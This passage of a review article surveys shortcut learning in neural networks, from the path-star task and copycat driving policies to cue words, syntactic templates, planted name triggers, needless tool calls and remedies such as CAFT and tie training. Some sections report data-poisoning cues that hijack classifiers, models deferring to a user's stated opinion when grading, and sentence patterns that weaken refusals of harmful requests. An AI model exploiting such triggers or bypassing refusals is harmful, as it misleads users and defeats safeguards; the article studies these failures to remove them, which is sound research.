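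They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a pretrained model with about a billion parameters, on 200,000 examples per graph. On graphs with 2, 5 and 20 arms of five nodes each, ordinary training gave accuracies of 50%, 20% and 5%. Training with insertions gave 100% on all three, even when the model didn't write an inserted piece before its answer. On a graph with two arms of ten nodes, the model trained with insertions stayed near 50% when it answered directly but reached 91% when it first wrote its own piece of the future (these pieces varied in length and position during training).

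The method also helped on a benchmark that requires a model to carry out a graph algorithm step by step, raising accuracy on the largest problems from 27% to 51%. Results on children's stories were mixed. When Thankaraj and colleagues specified a sentence that the story should reach, GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred their model's story 77% of the time over one from an ordinary model prompted with examples. Without such a goal, it preferred their model's stories only 40% of the time, apparently because of the endings.

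### A limit of next-token prediction, or of this task?

Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that the same failure could happen with stories. Suppose a friend betrays the hero, and we later learn that the friend was a double agent. The writer must have planned the revelation before writing the betrayal. But a model in training is given the betrayal before it has to predict the revelation, so it may learn to explain past events without learning to prepare for later ones. Bachmann and Nagarajan present this as a conjecture, and say it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text generation.

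Frydenlund's 2024 experiments give reasons to doubt it. Frydenlund trained small transformers 11 times in each setting and counted the runs that reached 95% accuracy. With the edges shuffled, no left-to-right model succeeded. When the edges of each arm stayed together and in order, and the start and goal came before the graph, every run succeeded with two to five arms. But that version is much easier, because the first step is always a fixed distance before the goal in the list, so a model can find it by position.

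The results with shuffled edges and a model that reads the whole text in both directions are more informative. Frydenlund gave the model the same graphs with different goals, which discourages accidental associations between particular nodes, and used more layers. Between 91% and 100% of runs then succeeded. Frydenlund also proved that a left-to-right transformer can represent a correct solution, so the difficulty is in learning it.

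Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, then got left-to-right models to learn the shuffled version. These models trained on up to 100 million fresh examples. Plain training still failed, even on graphs with nine nodes in total, but each of these changes produced successful runs on small graphs:

- hiding some of the earlier answer nodes, or replacing them with random ones
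- training the model to rank all the remaining nodes of the arm in order, above every other node
- adding extra branches to the training graphs
- using any node on the arm as the goal, instead of only the last one
- mixing arms of different lengths

Changing the goal, the most instructive of these methods, gives the model easy versions of the problem along with the hard one. On the arm 4 8 2 7, a goal of 8 gives away the first step, a goal of 2 requires going back one step, and a goal of 7 requires going back two. The model can still use the cheat on every later node, so the cheat alone can't be what makes the task unlearnable. Frydenlund argues that the original task is hard because, once the model uses the cheat to predict the other nodes, the data contain no easier versions of the backward trace. However, all of these methods struggled on larger graphs, and changing the goal succeeded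 in only 3 of 20 runs under conditions closer to the original ones.

In another of these experiments, the model first had to write down the first and last node of every arm, sorted by number. This only requires following edges from one end of each arm to the other, without choosing an arm, but just 4 of 80 runs learned the task. Frydenlund concludes that the hard part is reconstructing an arm from shuffled edges, not planning. This seems right for the path-star task, and it weakens the analogy with stories, which aren't presented as a shuffled list of links.

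Whether the loss includes the prompt also matters. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained their models to predict only the answer. Trainin and colleagues had left-to-right transformers predict the list of edges too, as in ordinary pretraining, and the models then reached at least 95% accuracy within 50 million examples in most settings. They aren't sure why. The order of the edges is random, but every node between the start and the end of an arm appears in two edges, so training on the list may reward a model for keeping track of how the edges connect.

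Model size can also matter. Thankaraj and colleagues found that Llama-3.2-3B, a model about three times as large as their main one, solved the graphs with two or five arms of five nodes each after plain next-token training on the answers. It did no better than chance on graphs with 20 arms, or with two arms of ten nodes.

These results show that next-token training can teach a model to look ahead, but the evidence suggests it is an inefficient way to do so. Trainin and colleagues compared left-to-right transformers with masked diffusion models, which can fill in hidden tokens in any order. The diffusion models filled in the arm from the goal backwards and needed far fewer examples, and their advantage widened as the graphs grew. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) also reports that diffusion models reached near-perfect accuracy on graphs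 with five arms, where a left-to-right model did no better than chance, although success varied between runs.

The accuracy of Trainin and colleagues' left-to-right models rose in two jumps. The first came when the diffusion models were already solving the whole task, and probably marks when both kinds of model had learned to follow single edges. The left-to-right models learned to choose the arm only after a long plateau, so an experiment that stopped during the plateau would have recorded only a failure. The difference in efficiency disappeared when both kinds of model had to write the arm backwards or output only the first step. So diffusion models do well because they can put off the hard prediction until they have filled in the nodes that make it easy, not because they have a special ability to look ahead.

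A left-to-right model can do the same if it writes out the backward path before answering, which is one reason the failure may matter less for models that reason in text. But it may not learn to do this on its own. When Frydenlund had models first write the arm's nodes in any order, only some runs succeeded, and the models didn't converge on the backward order that would have made the task trivial.

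## Imitation policies that copy the previous action

In the path-star task, a model that is given the correct previous node can predict the next one without learning to choose an arm. Models that learn to control a car or a robot by imitating an expert can use a similar shortcut, because the expert's previous action usually predicts the next one very well.

Behavioural cloning trains a control model, or policy, on recordings of an expert. At each time step, the policy learns to predict the expert's action from what the expert saw, much as a language model learns to predict the next token. The usual loss is the squared difference between the predicted and actual actions, which doesn't measure whether the policy succeeds at its task, such as driving a car to its destination or keeping a robot upright.

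*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin et al., 2020) cites several studies in which policies did best with only the latest camera frame, even though a single frame doesn't show speed. Policies that also received past frames were better at predicting the expert's actions in recordings they hadn't trained on, and did worse only when they had to act, so overfitting doesn't explain the result.

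### A car that never starts

Suppose a car waits at a red light that turns green at the sixth time step. With 0 for braking and 1 for throttle, the expert's actions and the predictions of a policy that repeats the expert's last action are:

- expert: 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 1
- prediction: – 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1

The policy is right on eight of nine predictions. In a recording of 1,000 steps with one such change, it would be right on 998 of 999. But its prediction for the seventh step is right only because the expert pressed the throttle at the sixth. When the policy drives, it copies its own previous action, so it keeps braking and never presses the throttle.

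Wen and colleagues call this the copycat problem, and propose that it arises when successive expert actions are strongly correlated and the policy can recover the previous action from its observations. Past actions needn't be among the inputs, since two frames in which nothing has moved suggest that the car was braking. As with the nearest-noun shortcut, the harm comes from a change in the data, but here the policy causes the change by taking over from the expert.

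A policy could also learn to watch the light, which would lower its error further. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, give a rough argument for why training may not produce such a policy. Suppose the action changes unexpectedly in 1% of frames, and copying has an error of 1 on those frames and 0 on the rest, for an average of 0.01. If the policy that drives best has an average error of 0.02, perhaps because the images are hard to interpret, training selects copying. They acknowledge that the argument isn't rigorous, since another policy might drive well and have a lower error than copying.

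### How predictable the copies are

In the 2020 study, Wen and colleagues looked for copying in policies for six simulated robots, including a hopping leg and a two-legged walker. The policies received joint positions at the current and previous steps, but not velocities or forces. The researchers then trained a small network to predict each action from the nine before it, once on the expert's behaviour and once on the policy's. On every robot, the prediction error was lower for the policy, by a factor of about 3 to 38. The policies' actions were therefore much more predictable from their earlier actions than the expert's were.

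The robots on which this gap was larger also tended to earn a smaller share of the expert's reward. This correlation covers only six tasks, which differ in many other ways, but some robots also failed in ways consistent with copying the previous action. One walker fell because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent, and some simulated cheetahs never started to run. Past observations still helped on five of the six robots, so copying can limit their benefit without making a policy worse than one with no history.

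### Removing the previous action

The 2020 remedy splits the policy into an encoder, which turns the observations into features, and a decoder, which predicts the next action from those features. Another network, the adversary, is trained to reconstruct the previous action from the features, and the encoder is trained to make that reconstruction fail.

Removing everything about the previous action from the features would also remove information needed to predict the next action, because the two are usually almost the same. The adversary therefore also receives the true next action. At most steps, it can infer the previous action from this alone, so hiding the previous action in the features would not make its predictions worse. When the light turns green, however, the next action is throttle and the previous one was brake, so any feature that reveals the brake helps the adversary. The encoder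 is trained to maximise H(previous action | features, next action). The full method also penalises the total information that reaches the decoder.

Reward rose from 293 to 1,086 on the hopping robot, where the expert earned 1,780, and from 592 to 1,296 on the walker, where the expert earned 2,428. On a simulated humanoid, it rose only from 565 to 671, where the expert earned 4,963.

The method does discard useful information. On the hopping robot, the adversary without the extra penalty raised the error in predicting the expert's next action about tenfold, but it also more than doubled the reward. An adversary that didn't receive the next action raised the error further and led to a lower reward. Prediction error on expert recordings is evidently a poor way to choose between these policies.

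### Weighting the moments of change

The adversarial method didn't improve much on ordinary cloning when the observations were images. The 2021 remedy leaves the network alone and changes the loss. A small network first learns to predict each action from earlier actions only. Where it makes a large error, the expert was probably reacting to something new, so that frame gets more weight when the policy trains. (A related idea for language models gives more weight to tokens that need distant context.)

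In the example where the action changes in 1% of frames, giving those frames ten times the weight raises the average error of copying from 0.01 to about 0.09. A policy with an error of 0.02 on every frame still averages 0.02, so it now has the lower loss.

Wen and colleagues tested this in CARLA, a realistic driving simulator, on 100 drives through dense traffic. When the policies received the car's speed as an input, those that saw only the latest frame completed 42.7% of the drives, those that also saw past frames completed 33.0%, and those with past frames and weighting completed 43.4%. Weighting made up for the harm done by the past frames but added almost nothing more, probably because the most useful information in those frames was the speed, which the policies already had. Without the speed input, the completion rates were 9.2%, 25.7% and 36.8%, in the same order.

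Putting too much weight on frames where the action changes makes a policy neglect ordinary frames, and some policies then failed even to stay in their lane. Mistakes in the recordings could also get a high weight because they are hard to predict from earlier actions, although this didn't come up in the experiments.

Surprisingly, without the speed input, the weighted policy had a lower *unweighted* error on the training data than the policy trained to minimise that error. Ordinary training therefore missed a better solution. Copying the previous action may have kept it from finding that solution, much as the edge lookup did in the path-star task.

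### Predicting the change in action

*Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) uses two networks. A memory network reads the past and current frames and learns to predict the difference between the next action and the previous one. In the traffic-light example, the differences are 0 everywhere except for a single 1 when the light turns green, so the network can't predict them only from the fact that the car was braking. A second network predicts the action from the current frame and the memory network's internal features. The second network's loss can't alter the memory network, which might otherwise learn to pass on the previous action.

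Chuang and colleagues compared all three remedies on driving without a speed input and on robots seen through images:

| | Latest frame only | With history | Adversary | Extra weight | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving in dense traffic (successes out of 100) | 13.1 | 34.1 | 31.2 | 41.9 | 52.0 |
| Two-legged walker (reward) | 481 | 614 | 534 | 769 | 800 |
| Cheetah (reward) | 4 | 615 | 270 | 819 | 914 |

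Another method, DAgger, uses an expert to label the right action in situations that the policy's own actions led to. It reached 42.7 successful drives with 150,000 of these labels, while the other methods used none.

Another test replaced every past frame with a copy of the current one, so a moving car appeared to be standing still. The ordinary cloning policy then stopped in 40.88% of the cases where it had been driving on, compared with 22.96% for the weighted policy and 16.18% for the new policy.

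The memory network discards a lot of information. When its features alone controlled the car, every drive failed, so the missing information has to come from the current frame. Training also does little to make the network retain information that matters for the action but not for how the action changes.

Removing the previous action may not account for the whole gain. In one variant, the memory network learned to predict the previous action, which it was supposed to leave out, but the variant still completed 47.0 drives, against 34.1 for ordinary cloning with history. Much of the improvement may therefore come from giving the current frame its own network.

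### Do current robot policies still copy?

In driving research, *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) still describes copying as a significant challenge for imitation learning, and mentions remedies such as hiding the car's past positions in half of the training examples.

The evidence for robot arms is mixed, partly because many policies are now diffusion policies, which start from random noise and refine it in several steps into a chunk of future actions. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (Torne, Tang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the predictability measurement on three simulated tasks. Older policies, which output a single best guess, still acted more predictably than the expert. Diffusion policies had the opposite problem, with actions roughly 10 to 100 times less predictable from the previous action than the expert's.

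Torne and colleagues conclude that diffusion policies make too little use of the past. Their measurement alone doesn't establish this, since jerky movements are hard to predict whatever the policy attends to. But based on it, they trained policies to output their past actions along with the future ones, nearly the opposite of the adversarial remedy, and this worked well. On four real tasks that require memory, these policies succeeded 70% of the time on average, compared with 15% for policies without a history. Policies with a history but without the extra training almost never succeeded on three of the four tasks.

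Giving a policy its history can still hurt performance in current systems. In *BPP*, Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested diffusion policies on four other real tasks that require memory. Adding past frames raised success on two tasks and reduced it on the other two, and the average fell from 14.4% to 12.8%. In a task that involved moving two handfuls of marshmallows, the policy sometimes made the dropping motion with an empty gripper, as if replaying a demonstration, which is a broader failure than repeating the last action.

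They attribute it to missing histories in the training data. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with length, and skilled demonstrators rarely fumble, so a robot that misses a grasp soon has a history unlike any in training. In a simulated password-entry task, they trained the policy to track how many buttons it had pressed, which was the information it needed to remember. Tracking improved on expert recordings but got much worse on the policy's own attempts, and success fell from 55.5% to 19.0%.

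Predicting longer chunks of actions helped, perhaps because repeating the last action is a poor guess for the next 50. The paper's main remedy is to have a separate vision-language model pick out a few key past frames, such as the moment a drawer opens, and to discard the rest of the history. Average success on the real tasks rose to 53.6%, compared with 31.8% for past-action prediction. The policy loses any information between the key frames, and someone has to specify which events count for each task. On one task, a policy using plain history did equally well once there were enough demonstrations.

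The amount of data also matters. For *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained close to 200 policies. When demonstrations were scarce, long histories reduced success at pushing a block or fitting a part onto a peg, but the reduction shrank with more data. Long histories did not reduce success on an easy lifting task. They often failed badly with the network design used in the past-action study, which may explain some of the earlier pessimism. On their own version of the marshmallow task, Agarwal and colleagues got high success with 100 demonstrations and a plain history of 92 steps.

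The old puzzle did reappear in one of their experiments, the peg task with few demonstrations, where longer histories lowered both the error on held-out expert recordings and the success rate. This result came from a single training run with one network design. Copying may not be the cause. In a task where the robot had to push a block to the centre and then back to where it came from, the policies that failed with long histories mostly failed at pushing, and those that could push usually remembered which side the block had come from. Agarwal and colleagues say that nobody has yet tested rigorously whether diffusion policies learn a false causal link between the expert's past behaviour and its next action. When data were scarce, training on a mixture of short and long histories brought the long-history policies up to the level of the best short-history ones.

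Large and varied training data may make special remedies for copying unnecessary. In *MEM*, Torne, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) gave a large general-purpose robot policy a video memory of up to 54 seconds and written notes covering up to 15 minutes. Without any training against copying, it matched the same policy without memory on dexterous tasks that don't need memory. *MEM* credits data that vary in speed, skill and control frequency, but doesn't test that explanation separately. A version that received its video memory only in the last stage of training used it noticeably less well.

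The written notes leave out failed attempts. A demonstration usually contains the instruction "pick up bowl" once, while a robot may issue it three times before it succeeds. The policy did significantly worse on long kitchen tasks when it received a full log of its past instructions instead of the notes.

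## Surface cues in text and how they are removed

A language model that labels text can rely on a single word as a cue. When the task is to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither, the word "not" is a cue for contradiction, because people who write contradictions for a training set often just negate the first sentence. The model can then predict the label from that word without comparing the sentences, much as a driving policy can repeat its last action without using the traffic light.

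### Words that stand for a label

Local mutual information (LMI) measures how strongly a word w goes with a label y in a training set:

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) · log [p(y | w) / p(y)]

Here p(w, y) is the share of all word occurrences that are the word w in an example with label y. The logarithm compares the share of w's occurrences that fall under y with the same share for all words, so it is positive if w is more common under y than words are on average. The factor p(w, y) gives common words a higher score. The sum of LMI over all words and labels is the ordinary mutual information between a randomly chosen word occurrence and the label of its example.

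In a made-up training set of 1,000,000 words, a third of them under each of three labels, the scores might be:

| Word | Occurrences | Occurrences in contradictions | LMI with "contradiction" (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 60,000 | 20,000 | 0 |
| not | 10,000 | 6,000 | 0.0035 |
| unicycle | 10 | 10 | 0.000011 |

The score for "not" is 0.006 × ln(0.6/0.333). "Unicycle" is a more reliable sign of a contradiction because it occurs only in contradictions, but it is so rare that its score is about 320 times lower. This ranking makes sense for predicting what a network will pick up, because networks tend to learn frequent patterns first.

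In *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021) compared these scores with how much each word contributed to BERT-base's predictions. They estimated each contribution by adding up gradients as the input changed gradually from blank to the full text. On the task of comparing two sentences, the word that contributed most was in the top 5% by LMI in 25.3% of examples, and at least one of the three words that contributed most was in that top 5% in 66.0% of examples. On a fact-checking task, the figures were 10.8% and 31.4%.

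Du and colleagues take this as evidence of a strong preference for high-scoring words, but the percentages need a baseline. LMI favours common words, so the top 5% of distinct words may make up much of any ordinary sentence, and words picked at random would also often be among them.

Two of their other results are easier to interpret. In 94.6% of contradictions, the word that contributed most was in the second sentence, which the annotators wrote, although the right label depends on both sentences. They also planted a cue. In a tenth of the training examples where the second sentence followed from the first, they put an unusual quotation mark before the second sentence. When every test example had the mark, a smaller relative of BERT always answered that the second sentence followed. Its accuracy on ordinary examples was still 82%, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.

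To remedy this, they trained a second copy of the model on less confident targets. Each training example gets a shortcut score b between 0 and 1, based partly on whether the model relies on high-LMI words. The method raises the first model's probabilities to the power 1 − b and rescales them to add up to one. With b = 0.5, for example, probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 become 0.68, 0.16 and 0.16, and with b = 1 they become equal. The second model is therefore trained to be less confident when a cue is present.

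This raised BERT's accuracy from 75.4% to 77.1% on harder sentence pairs and from 52.2% to 58.0% on artificial pairs, with no loss on the ordinary test set. With the planted quotation mark, accuracy on contradictions rose from 0% to only 30.5%. BERT dates from 2018, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

### Sentence patterns

A cue can be a sequence of parts of speech rather than a particular word. "Where is Paris located?", for example, consists of an adverb, a verb, a proper noun and another verb. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) call a frequent sequence of this kind a syntactic template and examine whether language models associate such templates with subject areas. In their opening example, a model answered "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same sequence of parts of speech but no meaning.

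For a controlled test, they fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open models, on 21,606 facts drawn from Wikipedia. Each kind of fact, such as the country of a place or the genre of a work, had its own template. The wording was deliberately neutral, so the model might have to complete "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" with "France". They then changed the words while keeping the template, or used a template from another subject area. The model with 13 billion parameters gave these shares of correct answers:

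| Wording | Usual template | Template from another subject area |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words of the same types | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with different syntax | 84% | 50% |

Antonyms made almost no difference when the template stayed the same, which suggests that the template overrode the meaning of the words around the name. Random words did make a difference, so the template alone was not enough. The nonsense question about Paris looks like an exception. Changing the template caused a drop of about the same size in the models with 1 and 7 billion parameters.

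The neutral wording makes some dependence on syntax hard to avoid, though. The phrase "has a fundamental association with" doesn't indicate whether the answer should be a country or a genre, so the template is the main evidence apart from the name itself. A person would have the same difficulty. The experiment shows that these models can learn to treat a sentence pattern as a signal and keep using it when it misleads them, but not that they would prefer the pattern if the words also made the question clear.

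Shaib and colleagues also tested existing models on tasks from FlanV2, a collection of instructions for training language models. For each input, they classed a template as in-domain if the model answered correctly with the original wording, and as cross-domain if it didn't. They then replaced words with synonyms. OLMo-2-7B judged the sentiment of tweets correctly 85% of the time in-domain and 48% cross-domain, while GPT-4o was correct 69% and 36% of the time.

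Much of this gap may come from the way they sorted the templates. If a model fails with one wording, it will probably fail with a near-identical one, whatever the cause. By the researchers' own criteria, a model that relies on syntax should also do well in-domain when antonyms or random words break the meaning. OLMo-2-7B got only 46% right with antonyms and 15% with random words, which looks more like reliance on particular words. It is also the only model in the comparison known to have trained on this data, and Shaib and colleagues describe their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 as speculative for that reason. They did not test reasoning models. Their controlled experiment is better evidence than these comparisons. (They also found that unrelated sentence patterns could make some models less likely to refuse harmful requests.)

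### Cues that trigger a tool

In an agent, a cue can trigger an action. The researchers behind *Spurious Tool Use* trained a model with 7 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, with a reward only for correct final answers. The model could search the web or run Python code. Its training set contained 500 factual questions, which benefit from search, and 500 maths questions, which benefit from code. In each run, the researchers added one cue to every factual question, such as a label that looked like a reference to a web index. They then tested the model on maths questions with and without the cue. Its search rates, without the cue and then with it, were:

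| Cue | Harder maths | School maths |
|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | 2.7% → 22.6% | 0.9% → 40.1% |
| Instruction to put the answer between tags | 1.7% → 23.4% | 0.0% → 9.5% |
| Tag with the word "reference" | 1.8% → 9.5% | 1.2% → 21.3% |

A test of final answers can miss this behaviour, because the model can search, ignore the results and still solve the problem. Its accuracy on school maths was 83.0% with the web-index label and 84.4% without it.

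Attaching code-like cues to the maths questions did not produce a comparable rise in Python calls on factual questions. The proposed explanation is that a cue becomes linked to a tool only if the model has learned to use that tool well. Accuracy on the factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while accuracy on maths stayed between 45% and 50%. The link may depend on how much the model improves rather than how competent it is, because before training it already got 58% of the harder maths test questions right and only 25% of the factual ones. The cue's meaning also matters, since needless searches on maths rose by at most 3.5 percentage points when the researchers attached the code-like cues to the factual questions.

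The correlation also had to be strong. When 80% of the training questions with the answer-tag instruction were factual, the cue raised the search rate on harder maths by 11.7 points, but at 70% it had no effect. The researchers did only one training run per setting, so the threshold could easily differ in another run.

To prevent these searches, they added a penalty during training. A second language model judged whether each tool call was necessary, and each unnecessary call reduced the reward by half the amount a correct answer added. The search rate on maths fell to 0.3% or less, with or without the cue, and accuracy did not fall. This method does not require knowing the cue in advance. The published results for the penalty cover only maths questions, where the model had no need to search, so it is unclear how often it still searched when it should. The judge was also told to count double-checking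 as unnecessary, which could discourage some useful calls.

### Switching off attention heads

If developers know the cue, they can look for the parts of the network that carry it. Each attention layer in a transformer contains several heads, which compute attention weights separately and add their results together. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative, then looked for the heads that carried actors' names.

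In one experiment, researchers inserted one actor's name into some positive training reviews and another's into some negative ones. Only 0.3% of the training reviews, about 72, contained an inserted name, but accuracy fell by an average of 33 percentage points on test reviews containing the name associated with the wrong label. When 1% of the training reviews contained an inserted name, the model misclassified nearly all such test reviews.

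To trace the effect, they ran the model on a review with the cue name and on the same review with a neutral name, then copied activations from the neutral run into the cue run, one component at a time. The prediction changed most when they replaced the activations of a few heads in the late layers. These heads attended strongly to the name and pushed the output towards a label, using information that earlier layers had attached to the name. Copying only the activations along this route from a run with the "negative" actor into a run with a neutral name reproduced 57% of the accuracy loss on positive reviews, so other parts of the network must also contribute.

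Then they switched off the heads whose output most strongly favoured one label over the other. This table shows accuracy before and after:

| | Name linked to positive reviews | Original name | Name linked to negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 97.7% → 89.4% | 82.5% → 82.2% | 62.9% → 81.4% |
| Negative reviews | 31.6% → 61.8% | 72.5% → 73.1% | 88.7% → 74.8% |

The average drop in accuracy caused by a misleading name fell from 30 points to 6, and accuracy on reviews with their original names hardly changed. Where the name had pointed to the right label, the model lost 8 points of accuracy on positive reviews and 14 on negative ones. That loss is harmless if names should not affect the prediction, but it would matter if they still reliably indicated the label.

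The method requires access to the network's activations. Confirming that the heads carry the cue also requires pairs of texts with and without it. A head that carries the cue can also carry useful information. The heads in this test seem to have carried little besides the cue, but the test covers one small model and one kind of cue. Eshuijs and colleagues note that later heads can sometimes take over the function of those that are switched off.

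### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, intervene earlier, while the model is still learning. Their method, CAFT, starts from directions in the network's activations that correspond to unwanted concepts. If h is a vector of activations and v is a vector of length 1 in the direction of the concept, the method replaces h with

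h′ = h − (h · v) v

This removes the part of h that lies along v and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, if v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (5, 0), then h · v = 3 and h′ = (3.2, −2.4), which is at right angles to v. During fine-tuning, the later layers can't use the concept to reduce the loss, so the model has to learn the task some other way.

The main test was on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task starts to give harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. CAFT reduced these answers by a factor of 10 without reducing performance on the training distribution. It also worked on two other fine-tuning tasks.

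Developers don't need to alter the training data or collect examples of the new situation, but they must find the direction with interpretability tools, which are used to work out what a network's internal activations mean. They must also decide that the concept is unwanted. The projection removes everything the network represents along that direction, including anything useful. Unchanged performance on the training distribution shows only that the training task didn't require the removed information. Accuracy can fall if the concept is partly necessary for the answer, as word overlap was in the experiments by Joshi and colleagues.

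### Averaging over edited inputs

Users who can't retrain a model or inspect its activations can still change its input. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which an editor produces one version of the text for each value of the cue. The trained model makes a prediction for each version, and the answer is a weighted average of these predictions.

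One task is to judge whether a solution to a maths problem is correct. The cue is a final sentence in which the user calls the solution correct, calls it incorrect or expresses uncertainty, so editing only requires swapping that sentence. The other task is to tell attorneys from paralegals by their biographies, where the cue is the person's gender. To edit the biographies, the language model Claude Opus rewrote names, pronouns and other signs of gender.

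The difficult part is choosing the weights. The goal is the probability that a solution is correct given its content c alone, whatever the cue value s. The model supplies a probability for each combination of content and cue, and the law of total probability connects the two:

P(correct | c) = Σₛ P(s | c) · P(correct | c, s)

The best weight for each version is therefore P(s | c), which is how often texts with that content had that cue in the training data. Matton and colleagues point out that the trained model and unlabelled test texts don't generally determine these weights. A small example shows why. Leave out the uncertain user, and suppose the model gives a solution an 80% chance of being correct if the user calls it correct, and 20% if the user calls it incorrect. Two quite different training sets could lead to these predictions:

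| | Training set A | Training set B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions that the user called correct | 80% | 93% |
| Incorrect solutions that the user called correct | 20% | 47% |
| Chance of being correct, from the content alone | 50% | 67% |
| Best weights for the versions with "correct" and "incorrect" | 50% and 50% | 78% and 22% |

With training set A, the content gives even odds that a solution is correct, and the user's opinion multiplies them by 4 or by 1/4. With training set B, the content gives odds of 2 to 1, and the opinion multiplies them by 2 or by 1/8. Either way, the model ends up with odds of 4 to 1 or 1 to 4. Unlabelled test texts show how often users now call solutions correct, but that rate may have changed since training. If opinions in the new texts are unrelated to correctness, it is impossible to tell from unlabelled texts, however many there are, which training set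 the model learned from.

The analysis assumes that the cue shifts the log-odds by the same amount whatever the content. If so, equal weights still rank examples correctly, because a solution with better content has a higher probability in every version and so a higher average. But the average can be wrong. In the example, equal weights give 50%, which is right for training set A and too low for training set B.

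Matton and colleagues also tried to estimate the weights from the probability the model assigns to each edited text. This works if the model's text probabilities match the training data and the versions are equally natural apart from the cue. Their combined procedure runs three checks on unlabelled data, including whether nearly all the weight goes to the same cue value, and uses equal weights if any check fails.

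They fine-tuned six models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters on data with strong cues. For instance, users called 95% of the incorrect solutions incorrect, but only 5% of the correct ones. The results below are for models that also learned to predict the input text. The scores are AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen example of one class above one of the other, so guessing gives 0.5:

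| | Cue reversed | Cue unrelated to the label | Cue as in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, original input | 0.062 | 0.563 | 0.961 |
| Maths, averaged over edits | 0.725 | 0.725 | 0.725 |
| Occupation, original input | 0.271 | 0.747 | 0.988 |
| Occupation, averaged over edits | 0.930 | 0.924 | 0.921 |

Averaging prevented the collapse when the cue changed, but it substantially lowered maths scores when the cue remained reliable. This suggests that much of the models' apparent skill at grading came from relying on the user's opinion. Models without fine-tuning also mostly followed the opinion, scoring only 0.113 on the reversed maths test. Averaging removes the cue but can't give a model the ability to check the mathematics, and it raised this score to 0.609, which is better than guessing but still poor.

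The method requires knowing the cue and all its possible values, and being able to edit the cue without changing anything else. It also requires another prediction for each value. It is suitable only for cues that are irrelevant to the label, because editing out a word like "not" would usually change the right answer.

### Training on ties

The last method changes the training data and doesn't require a list of cues. It applies to preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of responses, one marked as better. In direct preference optimisation, a common form of this training, the loss on a pair is −log σ(m), where m is the margin by which the model favours the better response and σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ).

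Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, examine what happens when the better responses also tend to differ in some irrelevant way, such as length. They assume that the margin is a weighted sum of differences in features and that it stays small. Take one relevant feature, quality, and one irrelevant feature, length, each scaled so that the average squared difference is 1. Let μ_q and μ_l be the better response's average advantage in quality and length, and let ρ be the average product of the two differences. With unlimited data, the weight on length is then proportional to

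(μ_l − ρμ_q) / (1 − ρ²)

and the weight on quality follows from swapping μ_l and μ_q. With μ_q = 0.6, μ_l = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5, length gets 0.27 and quality 0.47. More data of the same kind would only estimate these weights more precisely.

The weight on length is zero if μ_l = ρμ_q. Moya and colleagues treat this as an exceptional case, but under the same approximation one would expect it if annotators chose on quality alone, with probabilities of the form the model assumes. A correlation between length and quality therefore isn't always enough to cause the problem. Length also has to predict the better response either more or less strongly than that correlation explains, perhaps because some annotators reward length itself.

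Tie training adds pairs of responses that are equally good but differ in irrelevant features. Either response is equally likely to carry the label "better", so the average loss on a tie is

−½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)]

The loss on a perfect tie is lowest when the margin m between the two responses is 0, where it equals 0.69. If the model favours the longer response by a margin of 2, the loss is 1.13, and training reduces it by lowering the weight on length. The tie doesn't change the weight on quality, because both responses have the same quality.

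Moya and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, which had to recommend one of two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined the better choice. Irrelevant details such as the building's age and the size of the lobby correlated almost perfectly with it in training. Accuracy depended on what happened to that correlation in the test:

| Training data | Correlation kept | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
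|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preferences | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With 30% ties that differ little in irrelevant details | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With 30% ties that differ a lot | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The amount of data was the same for both kinds of ties, so the extra 10 points on the reversed test must come from the larger differences. In a separate experiment with a small neural network, accuracy on reversed correlations stayed at about 25% when the ordinary preference data grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

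Some ties are much more useful than others. If the model has no preference between two responses, it learns nothing from a tie, and a few ties increase its reliance on irrelevant features. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, derived a formula for the effect of each tie, but it requires gradients and an estimate of the training loss's curvature. A rule that takes less computation is to pick the ties on which the model's current margin is largest, since irrelevant features affect it most there. On a similar hotel task with reversed correlations, 500 ties chosen this way gave 92.1% accuracy, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties. In another task, where the safer response was always better but usually contained more emojis in training, the accuracies were 68.4% and 59.3%. The advantage shrank as the number of ties chosen approached the size of the whole pool.

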